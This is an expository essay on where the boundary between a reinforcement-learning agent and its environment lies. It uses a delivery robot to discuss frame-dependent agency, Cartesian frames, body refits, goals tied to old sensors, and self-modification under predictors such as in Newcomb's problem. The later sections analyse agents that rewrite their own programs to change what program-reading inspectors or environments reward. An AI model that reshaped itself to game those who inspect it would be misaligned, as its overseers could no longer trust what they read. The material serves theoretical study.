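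If the shrinking is part of the agent, the environment has two contexts, the notice completely determines the reward, and the robot's prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 every day. If the shrinking is part of the environment, there is one context, the reward is a coin toss, and 0.5 is the correct expectation.

The learning algorithm picks the prediction with the smallest average squared error on its data. That error is 0.25 under both descriptions, because the algorithm only ever compares the number 0.5 with rewards of 0 and 1. It learns the same thing, takes the same action and earns 0.5 on average. The standard guarantee for such an algorithm is

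value of the learned policy ≥ v* − 2√(C × (ε + ε′)).

Here v* is the value of the best policy, which is 0.5 because there is only one action. C depends on how well the data cover the available actions, and with one action it is 1. The example sets ε, the error from limited data, to 0. The last term, ε′, is the average squared difference between the true expected reward and the closest prediction the agent can represent.

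| Where the shrinking belongs | True expected reward | ε′ | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent | 1 on A days, 0 on B days | 0.25 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |

Both guarantees are true, but the second is useless because the reward is never below 0. Jiang admits that nothing can go wrong with a single action and offers the case only as an illustration. He also proves a different guarantee, whose assumptions refer to contexts only through the predictions the agent can represent, averaged over data the agent could naturally collect. In this example, it gives 0.5 wherever the line is drawn. He doesn't recommend abandoning the older kind of analysis, which makes stronger assumptions but is mathematically easier.

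With a second action, the boundary also affects the best achievable value. Suppose the robot has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 on A days and another that gives a reward of 1 on B days. In the problem with two contexts, the best policy earns 1 a day. In the problem with one context, every policy earns 0.5 a day on average, and so does the actual robot, because it can't tell the notices apart. The robot's average reward under a fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary, because one can measure it over many days without deciding where the robot ends.

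Jiang calls the extreme case "boundary 0". It treats the outcome of every future chance event as part of the starting state, much as a simulator's memory includes the state of its random-number generator. Nothing in the environment is random after the start, and the optimal policy depends on knowing every outcome in advance, so no real robot could follow it. Whether the rewards are random and what the best possible score is therefore depend on where the boundary is drawn as well as on the system.

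Data can't always settle such questions. Jiang proves that for any fixed amount of data there are problems in which no algorithm can determine whether the agent's predictions include the true one noticeably better than by guessing. If there are enough different contexts, the robot is unlikely to meet any of them twice, and a reward determined by a context that never recurs looks like a coin toss. Repeating a context exactly would reveal the difference, but what counts as an exact repetition also depends on the boundary, because one could restore a simulator's whole memory or only replay the same observations and actions.

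The choice of boundary matters when an agent learns by copying an expert. Jiang constructs a case in which the expert's behaviour is optimal but useless to the learner. For example, a building might have two routes, each ending at a door with two buttons, only one of which opens it. The left button works half the time on the first route and nine times in ten on the second. The expert can read a label that identifies the right button, so it always gets through and has no reason to prefer either route. The learner can't read the label and should take the second route and press left, but it can't learn this from the expert's choice of route.

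In all of these cases the robot itself stays the same. But with a better lens that kept the notices distinguishable after shrinking, the robot with two buttons could learn to earn 1 a day instead of 0.5, whether the lens counted as part of the robot or part of the environment. Redrawing the boundary cannot raise the robot's earnings, so this gain is evidence of a real change.

### Agency relative to a frame

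Whether a system counts as an agent may depend on similar choices. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues listed the agent-environment boundary and embodiment among the topics that the field's basic mathematical language mostly can't express. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that it can only be measured relative to a reference frame.

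A frame consists of four choices, one for each condition in a definition that comes largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues.

| Condition for agency | What the frame has to specify |
|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | a boundary |
| It is the source of its own actions | a reference point, such as a set of causal variables |
| It has a goal | a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful |
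| It adapts its behaviour to its inputs | which changes in behaviour count |

Where we can reasonably draw the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example, a person feeling their way along a dark corridor with a stick uses it much like an extension of the arm, so we can count the stick as part of the agent. If the person stops to check the stick for cracks, it is an object in front of them, and we can draw the boundary around the person alone.

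To illustrate what it means for a system to be the source of its own action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They cite a method for finding agents in causal models, but its results depend on which variables the model includes. Goals are even easier to find, since one could describe a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no action could then be a mistake. Excluding such trivial goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

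The delivery robot illustrates the fourth choice. When its route is blocked one evening, the robot adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its policy over histories does.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but some frames are much better than others. Someone could draw a boundary around the robot's left wheel and a parcel on the third floor, but no simple rule would connect what enters that region with what leaves it. With a boundary around the whole robot, the rule "choose left unless blocked evenings outnumber clear ones" predicts every morning's choice. This difference comes from how the robot works, not from the observer's preferences. Lewandowski and colleagues' result has the same implication, because whether a patch of their grid meets the condition for behaving like an agent depends on the grid. Most of Abel and colleagues'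 examples show only that several frames are reasonable, which is a weaker claim than that the choice is arbitrary.

When they discuss how to choose a frame, they refer to Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful to understand certain systems as agents, and they suggest that this could become a principle for selecting frames by predictive or explanatory power. They can therefore reply that some frames are better than others, but that every verdict about agency is still relative to a frame. A car's speed is relative in the same way, even though it nearly always makes sense to measure it against the road.

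This reply works, but it makes the claim less radical. The relativity would hardly matter if predictive power always picked out the same frame, but the best frame probably depends on what one wants to predict. A building manager who wants to know when parcels will arrive can treat the whole robot as the agent. A technician who wants to know how the controller copes with a worn wheel has to treat the wheel as part of the controller's environment. So agency seems to be relative to a purpose, within limits set by how the system works.

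Abel and colleagues consider another objection, that moving the boundary just picks out a different system, which may naturally have different properties. They answer that their conclusion doesn't rest on the boundary alone, since the other three conditions also depend on a frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work.

What counts as self-modification also depends on where the boundary is drawn. When GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model, neither model modified itself, but the system made up of both models changed some of its own parameters. Drawing the boundary around each model is more useful for judging the risk of a bad edit, which could damage only the small model.

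### Comparing divisions of one world

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides mathematics for comparing boundaries. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing a world into an agent and an environment. It has a set A of acts, a set E of environment states, and an operation that gives an outcome a · e for every act a and state e. One can write it as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state.

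Suppose the delivery robot picks a body and a route before setting out. As before, wheels take 1 minute on a flat stretch and 10 on a flight of stairs, and legs take 3 minutes on either. The short route has ten flat stretches if the lift works, but if the lift is broken, five of them become flights of stairs. The long route has twenty flat stretches and doesn't use the lift. With the choice of body inside the agent, the frame looks like this, with outcomes in minutes:

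| Act | Lift works | Lift broken |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, short route | 10 | 55 |
| Wheels, long route | 20 | 20 |
| Legs, short route | 30 | 30 |
| Legs, long route | 60 | 60 |

Garrabrant and colleagues call it "externalizing" to move a choice from the agent to the environment. If a caretaker now fits the body every morning, the same eight outcomes form a different table:

| Act | Wheels, lift works | Wheels, lift broken | Legs, lift works | Legs, lift broken |
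|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 55 | 30 | 30 |
| Long route | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

In the first frame, the robot can guarantee delivery within 20 minutes by taking the long route on wheels. In the second frame, it can guarantee only 55 minutes, because the short route may take that long and the long route may take 60. Even if the robot could check its body before choosing a route, it could guarantee only 30 minutes, since it might have legs. The reverse operation, "internalizing", moves the choice of body back into the agent and restores the first table.

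The agent in the second frame is what Garrabrant and colleagues call a multiplicative subagent of the agent in the first. It is like one member of a two-person team in which the other member picks the body. They distinguish this from an additive subagent, which faces the same environment with fewer options. Their example is a driver who commits to not taking a certain country road. If the robot's designers weld its wheels on, this removes the two rows for legs from the first table, and the robot can still guarantee 20 minutes. In both cases the robot no longer chooses its body, but it loses much more when the caretaker chooses than when the designers have permanently attached wheels.

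The theory also treats two tables as describing the same situation if they match, apart from their labels, once duplicate rows and columns are removed from each. In the second table, the two columns for legs are identical, because a robot on legs takes the same time whether or not the lift works. They merge into one column, so the table no longer distinguishes a working lift from a broken one when the robot has legs.

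The theory has no rule for choosing a frame. Swapping the rows and columns of any table gives another valid frame, so there is one in which the lift is the agent and breaking down is one of its acts. The objection that some boundaries explain more than others therefore needs an answer from outside the theory. The 2021 paper also leaves probabilities to later work, so these tables show what an agent can guarantee but not how long it will take on average. For a robot that switches bodies during a trip, each act would have to be a complete plan for that trip.

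The tables give Sutton and Barto's "arbitrarily" a precise meaning. A frame has an outcome in every cell, so the agent must be able to perform each act in every state of the environment. "Legs, short route" can be an act only if the robot can have legs in every column. If we add a column for mornings when the workshop has no legs in stock and the lift is broken, the row has to become "ask for legs, short route". Its entry in the new column is 55, because the robot makes the trip on wheels. Asking is still the robot's own act, but which body it gets now depends partly on the environment.

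## Does a new body mean a new problem or a new position?

Suppose the delivery robot asks the workshop for legs and gets them. The corridors, parcels and stairs haven't changed, but the output "forward" now has a different effect, and the robot can reach rooms that it couldn't reach on wheels. We can describe this as a new decision problem or as a new position in the same problem.

On one view, each body defines its own decision problem, and these problems form a family. The refit moves the robot from the wheels problem to the legs problem. On the other view, there is a single problem whose state includes the robot's body, location and battery charge. Here the refit changes the robot's position within the problem, much as taking the lift to the third floor does.

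Researchers use both descriptions. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) considers a family of decision problems with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition models, the rules for which state follows each action. A solution is the pair of transition model and policy that earns the most reward. In one example, a driver can change her car's tyres or engine as well as how she drives. The agent may do the configuring itself, or an outside supervisor may, such as a manager who rearranges a supermarket to suit its customers. *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assigns the choice of transition model to a "configurator" and the choice of actions to the agent, so the agent's policy doesn't include choosing a body.

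Yuan and colleagues first treat each robot design as a separate decision problem, in a two-level search that finds the best policy for each design and then picks the design whose best policy gets the most reward. Their own method instead puts the current design into the state and lets the agent's actions change it. *Evolving the Complete Muscle* (2026) uses the same form for simulated muscles. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the state also includes the soft robot's current shape.

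### Building the enlarged problem

Let B be the set of possible bodies. For each body b, the family contains a decision problem M(b), with its own actions and the probabilities

p(s′, r | s, a; b) = the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when an agent with body b takes action a in state s.

If the agent can't observe the state directly, M(b) also specifies the probability of each observation in each state, which depends on the body's sensors.

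The enlarged problem has a state for every pair (b, s), where b is the current body and s is everything else. In that state, the agent can take any of the actions in M(b), or it can take a body-changing action, "refit to b′". The consequences are:

- Ordinary action a: the state changes from (b, s) to (b, s′), with reward r, with probability p(s′, r | s, a; b).
- Refit to b′: the state changes from (b, s) to (b′, s′), with reward r, with probability q(s′, r | s; b, b′).

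The function q describes the refit, including where it leaves the robot and what it costs. (A refit that can fail needs a further outcome, in which the robot keeps body b.)

If we remove every refit from the list of actions, a robot that starts on wheels can reach only states of the form (wheels, s), with the same probabilities and rewards as in the wheels problem. Dropping the label "wheels" from these states gives M(wheels). The same is true of every other body, so the enlarged problem without refits is the whole family of problems, with no action leading from one to another.

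The enlarged problem can't be derived from the family, because the family doesn't determine q. For example, two workshops might offer the same wheels and legs at different prices. The family would be the same for both, but the enlarged problems would differ, and so might the robot's best action.

This method recovers the family only if no action except a refit changes the body. If driving wears down the wheels, the robot's ordinary actions change its body too, and a problem in which the wheels stay new is an idealisation. The enlarged problem can include wear by letting ordinary actions change b. Christov-Moore and colleagues list several ways to do this in a simulation, such as weakening an agent's motors over time or adding a new action when it acquires a tool.

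### What a refit is worth

On wheels, the robot earns 1 per step, which is worth 10 in total with the usual discount factor of 0.9. On legs it would earn 3 per step, worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A refit takes one step, during which the robot earns nothing, and costs c. In the enlarged problem, the value of refitting is therefore

−c + 0.9 × 30 = 27 − c.

This is more than the 10 from staying on wheels whenever c is below 17. If c is 5, the refit is worth 22 and the robot should take it, but if c is 20, the refit is worth only 7 and the robot should keep its wheels.

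Neither single-body problem includes the choice of whether to refit. In the wheels problem, the robot can only decide how to deliver on wheels, and in the legs problem it already has legs. Someone who solves both and compares the results will prefer legs by 30 to 10, whatever the refit costs. That comparison is right for a designer who is building a new robot and can have either body for the same price, but a robot that already has wheels must also count the refit cost of 20. Metelli and colleagues note that changing the configuration is usually more expensive than changing the policy, but their definition of the best configuration-policy pair leaves out the cost of switching configurations.

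Subtracting a penalty from the value of each body would fix the comparison for a single choice at the start, but not for plans that change the body partway. In the earlier example of routes with stairs, the fastest plan was to set out on wheels and switch to legs at the stairs, and no member of the family contains that plan.

If the agent can change its own body, the enlarged problem seems the better description. A decision problem should not depend on what the agent chooses, but the wheels problem does, since it applies only while the robot chooses not to refit. The Markov requirement on states also favors the enlarged problem, because whether the robot had a refit yesterday affects what "forward" does today.

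Describing a new body as a new problem can still be accurate. If nothing the agent does can affect its body, it will only ever face one problem in the family, so describing the others adds nothing. If a refit is permanent, the robot faces exactly the legs problem once the refit is finished. "A new problem" then describes the robot's future correctly, although it leaves out the decision that led there.

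### A better sensor

New legs improve what the robot can do, but a new sensor can be valuable without improving the result of any action. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the robot may open only one. Without a sensor, it wins half the time, so its expected value is 0.5. With a sensor that indicates the correct door 90% of the time, the robot can follow the sensor and raise its expected value to 0.9. Opening the left door when the prize is behind it yields 1 with or without the sensor.

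In the family, the two problems differ only in their observations. In the enlarged problem, fitting the sensor moves the robot from (no sensor, prize left) to (sensor, prize left), or from (no sensor, prize right) to (sensor, prize right). Its belief about the prize is still fifty-fifty after the fitting and shifts to 90:10 only when the sensor indicates a door. The robot's position therefore changes twice, first when its body changes and again when its belief does.

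The sensor's value depends on what the robot already knows. Suppose the robot has read a note and now believes with probability 0.95 that the prize is on the left. The chance that the prize is on the left and the sensor wrongly indicates the right is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, while the chance that the prize is on the right and the sensor correctly indicates it is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Even if the sensor indicates the right-hand door, then, the prize is more likely to be behind the left one. The robot will open the left door whatever the sensor indicates, so the sensor is worth nothing to it. Legs, by contrast, could be useful even to a robot that knew everything about the building.

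### Moving the agent and rearranging the world

If the body is just one more part of the state, changing the body might seem no different from moving to another room or installing a ramp. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) discuss a similar question in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, using simulated agents that can rebuild their surroundings.

Salge and colleagues put their agents in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five layers. The agents can pick up, place and destroy blocks. The controller picks whichever action leads to the most empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it senses later. In this world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of locations the agent could reach in 15 steps, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 random sequences of actions.

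Salge and colleagues ran the same controller for 1,000 turns in three bodies. The agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase. The flying agent cleared blocks away, which are only obstacles to a flyer. The agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, since it could never have got out of a hole. They then estimated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have in the same place. Of the climber and the flyer, each was better suited than the other to the world it had made. Neither body is better in general, so the value of a body depends on the rest of the state. The enlarged problem allows for this because it gives a separate value to every pair (b, s).

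Salge and colleagues point out that an agent walking to a better spot in a maze and an agent building a staircase both just change the state of the world, and that the two changes are "formally of the same kind". But they think embodiment still separates them. If the agent were removed and a second one placed somewhere in the same world, the second agent would get no benefit from the first one's good spot in the maze, but it could use the staircase if its body were similar.

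This test is useful, and we can apply it to the refit. If the delivery robot leaves on its new legs and another robot arrives on wheels, the newcomer gains nothing, so the refit is like a move through the maze. A ramp would have helped the newcomer. But if the agent is only the controller, then a new controller plugged into the same machine inherits the legs, and the refit looks more like the ramp. So we have to decide where the agent ends before we can use the test. The refit calculation doesn't depend on that decision, because the robot sends the same signals and faces the same costs either way.

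### Bodies that nobody has listed

The enlarged problem requires a set of bodies, a rule for what each refit does and a single reward scale for all the bodies, any of which may be missing. The figure of 27 − c also assumes that the robot can use its legs well from the first step, which may be false.

A rule can define the set of possible bodies without listing them. If the robot has ten attachment points and each can hold one of 30 kinds of part or stay empty, there are 31¹⁰, or about 820 trillion, possible bodies, and the rule "any part or none at any point" covers them all. A problem arises when a useful body falls outside every rule the robot has. For example, suction pads might let it climb the lift shaft, but it doesn't know that they can be mounted.

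Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, model an agent that knows some of its possible actions and suspects there are others. A special "explore" action gives it a chance of discovering one. They mention humanoid robots with more than 20 degrees of freedom. Designers can program a few basic actions for such a robot, such as walking on a level surface, but can't anticipate everything it might usefully do on uneven rocks.

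Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as if it had known every action from the start depends on how likely it is to make a discovery. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), which reviews the model for use with robots, gives the key quantity as D(1, t), the probability of finding a new action on attempt t if there is one left to find. Suppose that for the suction pads this probability is 1/(t + 1)², so the robot has a chance of 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The chance that it never finds them is

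3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

The robot could search forever and still have a 50% chance of never finding the pads. If the probability of success on attempt t falls more slowly, as 1/(t + 1), the chance of having found nothing after t attempts is also 1/(t + 1). The robot then finds the pads eventually, but has a 1% chance of still searching after 99 attempts. With a constant 10% chance of success per attempt, the chance that it is still searching falls to 1% after about 44 attempts.

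Halpern and colleagues prove that if an agent is too unlikely to discover a missing action, no agent can be sure of learning to act near-optimally. This can hold even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it would bring. A robot might know that some body would give it a reward of 3 per step without knowing which body.

An engineer who knows about suction pads could write down the enlarged problem that includes them, so in this case the problem exists and the robot has a position in it. But the robot can't use that problem to plan. It can at most treat exploring as one more action and guess how likely a discovery is.

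### Refits with uncertain results

Uncertainty about what a refit will do is less of an obstacle. The robot can handle it the way it handles the prize behind the doors, by treating the unknown fact as part of the state and holding a belief about it. Suppose legs earn 3 per step if they grip the polished floors and nothing if they slip, with equal probability, and the robot can't undo the refit. On average, legs are worth 15, so the refit is worth 0.9 × 15 − c = 13.5 − c. The robot should refit only if c is at most 3.5, compared with 17 when it was sure the legs would work.

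The robot benefits from being able to reverse the change. Suppose it can return to wheels by giving up another c in reward and spending another step without reward. It can then try the legs for one step and go back if they slip, and going back is worth 9 − c from that point. The whole plan is worth about 17.1 − 1.4c, and the largest c the robot should accept rises to about 5.1.

The calculation can go badly wrong if the robot's beliefs are mistaken. A robot that is certain its legs will grip will accept a loss of 5 for a permanent refit and expect a value of 22. If the legs slip, it gets −5, when it could have had 10 by doing nothing.

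Agents usually correct such mistakes by experience. RMAX, the learning algorithm that Halpern and colleagues build on, treats anything it hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, so it tries everything until it has enough evidence. For two states, a maximum reward of 3, a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerated error of 1 point per step, its formula for "often enough" gives about 13.8 million trials of each action in each state. That number comes from a worst-case guarantee, and a practical learner would need far fewer trials. But a robot that loses 5 points with each refit could hardly go through a dozen of them to find out whether legs grip, and it can try a permanent refit only once. It would have to get its evidence elsewhere, for example from a simulation or from another robot that already has legs.

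### Goals that refer to the old body

The enlarged problem needs a common reward scale, because the robot has to compare rewards earned on wheels with rewards earned on legs to decide on a refit. If the two bodies are treated as separate problems, the scale of the rewards in each doesn't matter. Doubling every reward in the legs problem, for example, would leave the best way of walking unchanged. But in the enlarged problem it would raise the value of the refit from 27 − c to 54 − c, and the robot would accept any cost below 44.

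A goal may also assign no score to the new body. A utility function scores histories, and a new sensor adds observations to those histories that the old function may not cover. Suppose the robot scores 1 whenever its colour camera shows the green light above a delivery hatch, and the workshop then replaces the camera with an infrared one. None of the new images is green. The robot may be delivering as many parcels as before, but its score under the old goal is now either zero or undefined.

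de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examines a closely related problem. An agent replaces its model of the world with a better one, and its goal, which refers to things in the old model, may have no clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five places.

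de Blanc translates the goal by looking for a mapping between the two models that makes each as good as possible at predicting what the other predicts. The best result from ten runs matched the left end with the left end and the right end with the right end, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal gave 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what one would hope for. But the method relies on both models having the same two moves and the same three observations. De Blanc assumes that an agent's embodiment fixes these, and he leaves the case of replaced sensors or motors to others. As it stands, then, the method doesn't apply to a new body that brings new inputs or outputs.

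Hibbard suggests defining the utility function over the agent's learned model of its environment rather than directly over its observations. The designer specifies what a delivered parcel is, and the agent looks for whatever in its model fits the specification. A robot with such a goal could switch to an infrared camera and keep the goal, as long as its new model still contains parcels and rooms. Hibbard concedes that this complicates the utility function, because the designer has to write it before knowing what the agent's model will look like.

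Goals that concern the body are harder to carry over to a new one. Christov-Moore and colleagues discuss agents that learn to keep internal quantities close to set levels, as an animal does with its temperature. Suppose the delivery robot also loses 2 points at every step when its tyre pressure is outside the normal range. On legs it has no tyres, so there is no pressure reading. If a missing reading counts as normal, the refit is worth 27 − c as before. If it counts as zero pressure, the robot earns only 3 − 2 = 1 per step on legs, and the refit is worth 9 − c, so the robot should refuse it even if c = 0. The original goal doesn't specify how to treat a missing reading, so someone has to decide.

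Salge and colleagues want a motivation that doesn't have this difficulty. They observe that a person who loses a leg keeps much the same motivations and adapts them, and they propose that an agent could use a measure such as empowerment to choose desirable changes to its own body. Empowerment can be calculated for any body, but because it depends on how many outcomes an agent can tell apart, a sharper sensor can raise it without extending what the agent can do. A robot that can reach four rooms but can distinguish only two kinds of room has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment. With a camera that distinguishes all four, it has 2 bits, although it can't go anywhere new. A robot could also have high empowerment without ever delivering a parcel, so this solution works only for designers willing to accept a different goal.

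### Skills learned in another body

The value of 30 for legs assumes that the robot walks as well as its legs allow. A robot that has only used wheels probably won't. Metelli and colleagues warn that a policy learned under a poor transition model may do badly under the best one. They also point out that the best environment for an agent may depend on which policies it has access to, so a robot whose controller can't manage walking may be better off on wheels.

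*AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well skills carry over between simulated robots. It describes each robot as a separate MDP with its own states, actions, rewards and transitions. These MDPs share only the time horizon and discount factor. The benchmark has 18 kinds of robot and two tasks. In "reach", the robot has to bring the end of its arm to a target, and in "push" it has to push a block across a line. One neural network learns to control several robots and is then tested on a robot it has never controlled.

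The network's input describes the robot's body with 48 numbers for each link, covering its shape, joint and other properties. So although Parakh and colleagues describe a family of problems, the network already learns a policy for one larger problem, in which the body is part of the state but no refit can change it.

Skills transferred well when the new robot was a simple arm of the same type with different proportions. On the reach task, the best version of the network scored 61.9 on the new arm (a random policy scores 0), compared with 25.6 for a baseline trained on a single robot. The same architecture scored only 12.3 without changes to how it predicted rewards and chose movements.

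Transfer was much worse when the new robot had a different structure. A network trained on nine types of arm had a 0% success rate at pushing the block with a tenth. Extra practice on the new robot helped and was much more efficient than learning from scratch. But even after 30,000 steps of practice on the reach task, the network still performed much worse than one trained on that robot alone.

These results cover two simple tasks, and no robot changed its own body, so they are only indirect evidence about refits. Larger models that learn from many real robots have done better. Parakh and colleagues argue that these models are usually tested on robots that also appear in their training data, so it's hard to tell how well they would work on a new body. The benchmark still shows that including the body in a policy's input isn't enough to make its skills transfer.

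An agent might avoid a sudden loss of skill by changing gradually. Metelli and colleagues propose an algorithm that moves the policy and the transition model part of the way towards better ones. It sets the size of each step using a lower bound on the improvement, which subtracts a penalty for large changes, so performance should never fall. The method could suit a robot that lengthens its adjustable legs a few millimetres at a time while relearning its gait. It wouldn't help with the switch from wheels to legs, which has no halfway stage, and it requires the agent to know the possible transition models in advance.

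For the delivery robot, a period of relearning can easily outweigh the benefit of legs. Suppose it earns nothing for n steps after the refit while it learns to walk, and then earns 3 per step. The refit is worth

0.9ⁿ⁺¹ × 30 − c.

With nine steps of practice and a free refit, this comes to about 10.5, slightly more than the 10 from staying on wheels. With ten steps, it comes to about 9.4. So if the robot needs ten or more steps to learn to walk, it should keep its wheels even if the refit is free.

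The enlarged problem doesn't include this loss, because the value of a state is calculated for the best possible policy from then on. Including the loss would require the state to record how well the robot can currently walk, which means putting part of the robot's policy into the state alongside its body.

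## When the environment reads or runs the agent's own program

A robot's skill at walking can go into the state in the same way as its legs. Let the state record how many steps of practice the robot still needs. This number depends on its parameters and its learning rule, so the robot can lower it by changing either. Suppose the refit is free and the robot needs ten steps of practice with its present learning rule. It can also spend one step without reward to install a rule that needs only five. A robot on wheels then has three options:

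- keep delivering on wheels: 10
- refit at once: 0.9¹¹ × 30, or about 9.4
- install the new rule and then refit: 0.9 × 0.9⁶ × 30, or about 14.3

Legs are worth having only if the robot changes its learning rule first. The enlarged problem can represent the plan of changing the rule and then fitting legs, because installing a learning rule now moves the robot between states, just as fitting legs does.

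Something outside the state still has to compare the three numbers. The value of a state s is

V(s) = the highest expected value of [r + 0.9 × V(s′)] that any action offers,

and the state doesn't describe whatever picks the action. To include it, let the state also record the complete program that determines the robot's every move, including any changes to the program itself. The formula then has no maximum in it:

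V(s) = expected value of [r + 0.9 × V(s′)].

The robot's state is worth 10 if its stored program keeps it on wheels, and 14.3 if the program installs the new rule and then refits. A robot with the wheels program can't decide to move to the better state, because its program already determines that it won't.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) include a learning agent's memory in the state so that its policy is fixed, as a Markov decision process requires. They also note that combining a policy with a Markov decision process gives a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities and no choices. The agent's body, parameters and learning rule can therefore all be part of the state, as long as some rule for choosing stays outside it. If the whole decision procedure is in the state, the model predicts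 what the agent will do but leaves it nothing to decide.

For most purposes, it is better to leave the program out, but this fails when something in the environment responds to the program itself.

### A predictor that reads the program

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose the agent is the delivery robot, and the predictor reads its program and always predicts its choice correctly.

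| Program the predictor read | Reward for the closed box alone | Reward for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 0 | 1,000 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. Suppose the robot's program takes both boxes, but the robot can rewrite it on the evening before the predictor reads it. Rewriting the program to take only the closed box would cause the predictor to fill that box, so the robot would get 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite. This holds even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability p, the robot expects p × 1,000,000 with the rewrite and (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 without it, so the rewrite raises its expected payoff whenever p is above 50.05%.

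By the same reasoning, if the robot waits until the morning after the prediction, rewriting itself to take only the closed box would lose it 1,000. By then it can't change what is in the closed box, and in both rows of the table it gets 1,000 more by taking both boxes.

The evening's rewrite also has to last. If the robot becomes a one-boxer but still reasons causally about changes to itself, it will want to change back in the morning. A predictor that reads the whole program will foresee this and leave the box empty. The prediction depends on the robot's policy over histories, and a program that is set to take one box tonight but would rewrite itself tomorrow to take both has a two-boxing policy. To get the million, the robot has to install a program that will still decline the extra 1,000 dollars in the morning.

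The master's thesis *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) models a similar problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A woman is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if he judges she will pay him when they arrive. He judges correctly 98% of the time. Surviving is worth 1,000,000 to her and paying costs 20, so a hitchhiker who would pay expects 0.98 × 999,980, or about 980,000, while one who wouldn't pay expects 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000.

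In Miles's model, the driver's judgement is a sensor that takes the hitchhiker's program as input, which an ordinary decision process cannot represent. Miles simplifies the story by having the driver and hitchhiker act simultaneously and claims that this loses no information, but it omits the moment in the city when the hitchhiker is already safe and could keep her money. That moment is what makes the problem hard for a causal reasoner.

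### Modification-independent beliefs

The result that a change of policy leaves the decision problem unchanged depended on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the agent's beliefs are modification-independent, meaning that they don't depend on which policies it has named. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption. The robot waits overnight whether or not it has rewritten itself, but the probability that it finds a full box in the morning is 1 if it named the one-boxing policy and 0 if it didn't, so a change of policy alters the payoffs it faces.

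A robot's payoffs can change even if its behaviour doesn't. The forum post *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* describes a mother who will pay for lunch if her child, a self-modifying agent, becomes repulsed by eating animals. She can tell whether the change is real, so the child can't get the free lunch just by ordering a salad. For the delivery robot, suppose an inspector reads its program and adds 1 to its reward per step if the program contains no instruction to smash parcels in the basement. The robot never goes to the basement, so it makes the same deliveries with or without the instruction. It earns 1 per step with the instruction, for a total of 10, and 2 per step without it, for a total of 20.

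Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would value these two programs equally, because an instruction for a situation that never arises doesn't change a program's expected value. This is harmless as long as nobody reads the program. If an inspector reads it, the robot needs beliefs about how the inspector will respond to each program the robot might adopt.

Recording the readable part of the program in the state fixes this. Deleting the basement instruction then moves the robot to a better position in an enlarged problem, as fitting legs did. But some other part of the robot still has to decide whether to delete the instruction, and the inspector might read that part too. The forum post suggests that it isn't too hard to work out from outside which class of algorithms does best in a problem like this, but says there is no general theory of how to make such decisions, comparable to an ordinary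 decision theory. According to the post, changes that affect the agent's ability to modify itself will probably cause the most trouble.

### Programs that the environment can overwrite

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) study agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite themselves, in an environment that can read their code but not change it. Their Simpleton Gambit tests whether such an agent would accept a change that harms it. An agent that accepts may no longer be able to pursue its utility function, so it is mortal even though only it can change its code.

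The companion paper by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also lets the environment write to the program. Each step goes as follows:

1. An infinitely fast device outside the world runs the agent's current program on the history so far.
2. The program outputs an action and proposes a next program.
3. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next, which may differ from the proposal.

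The agent uses its present utility function to evaluate an action, taking into account what the returned program would do. In the 2016 paper's terms, it is a realistic agent that must also predict changes it didn't initiate.

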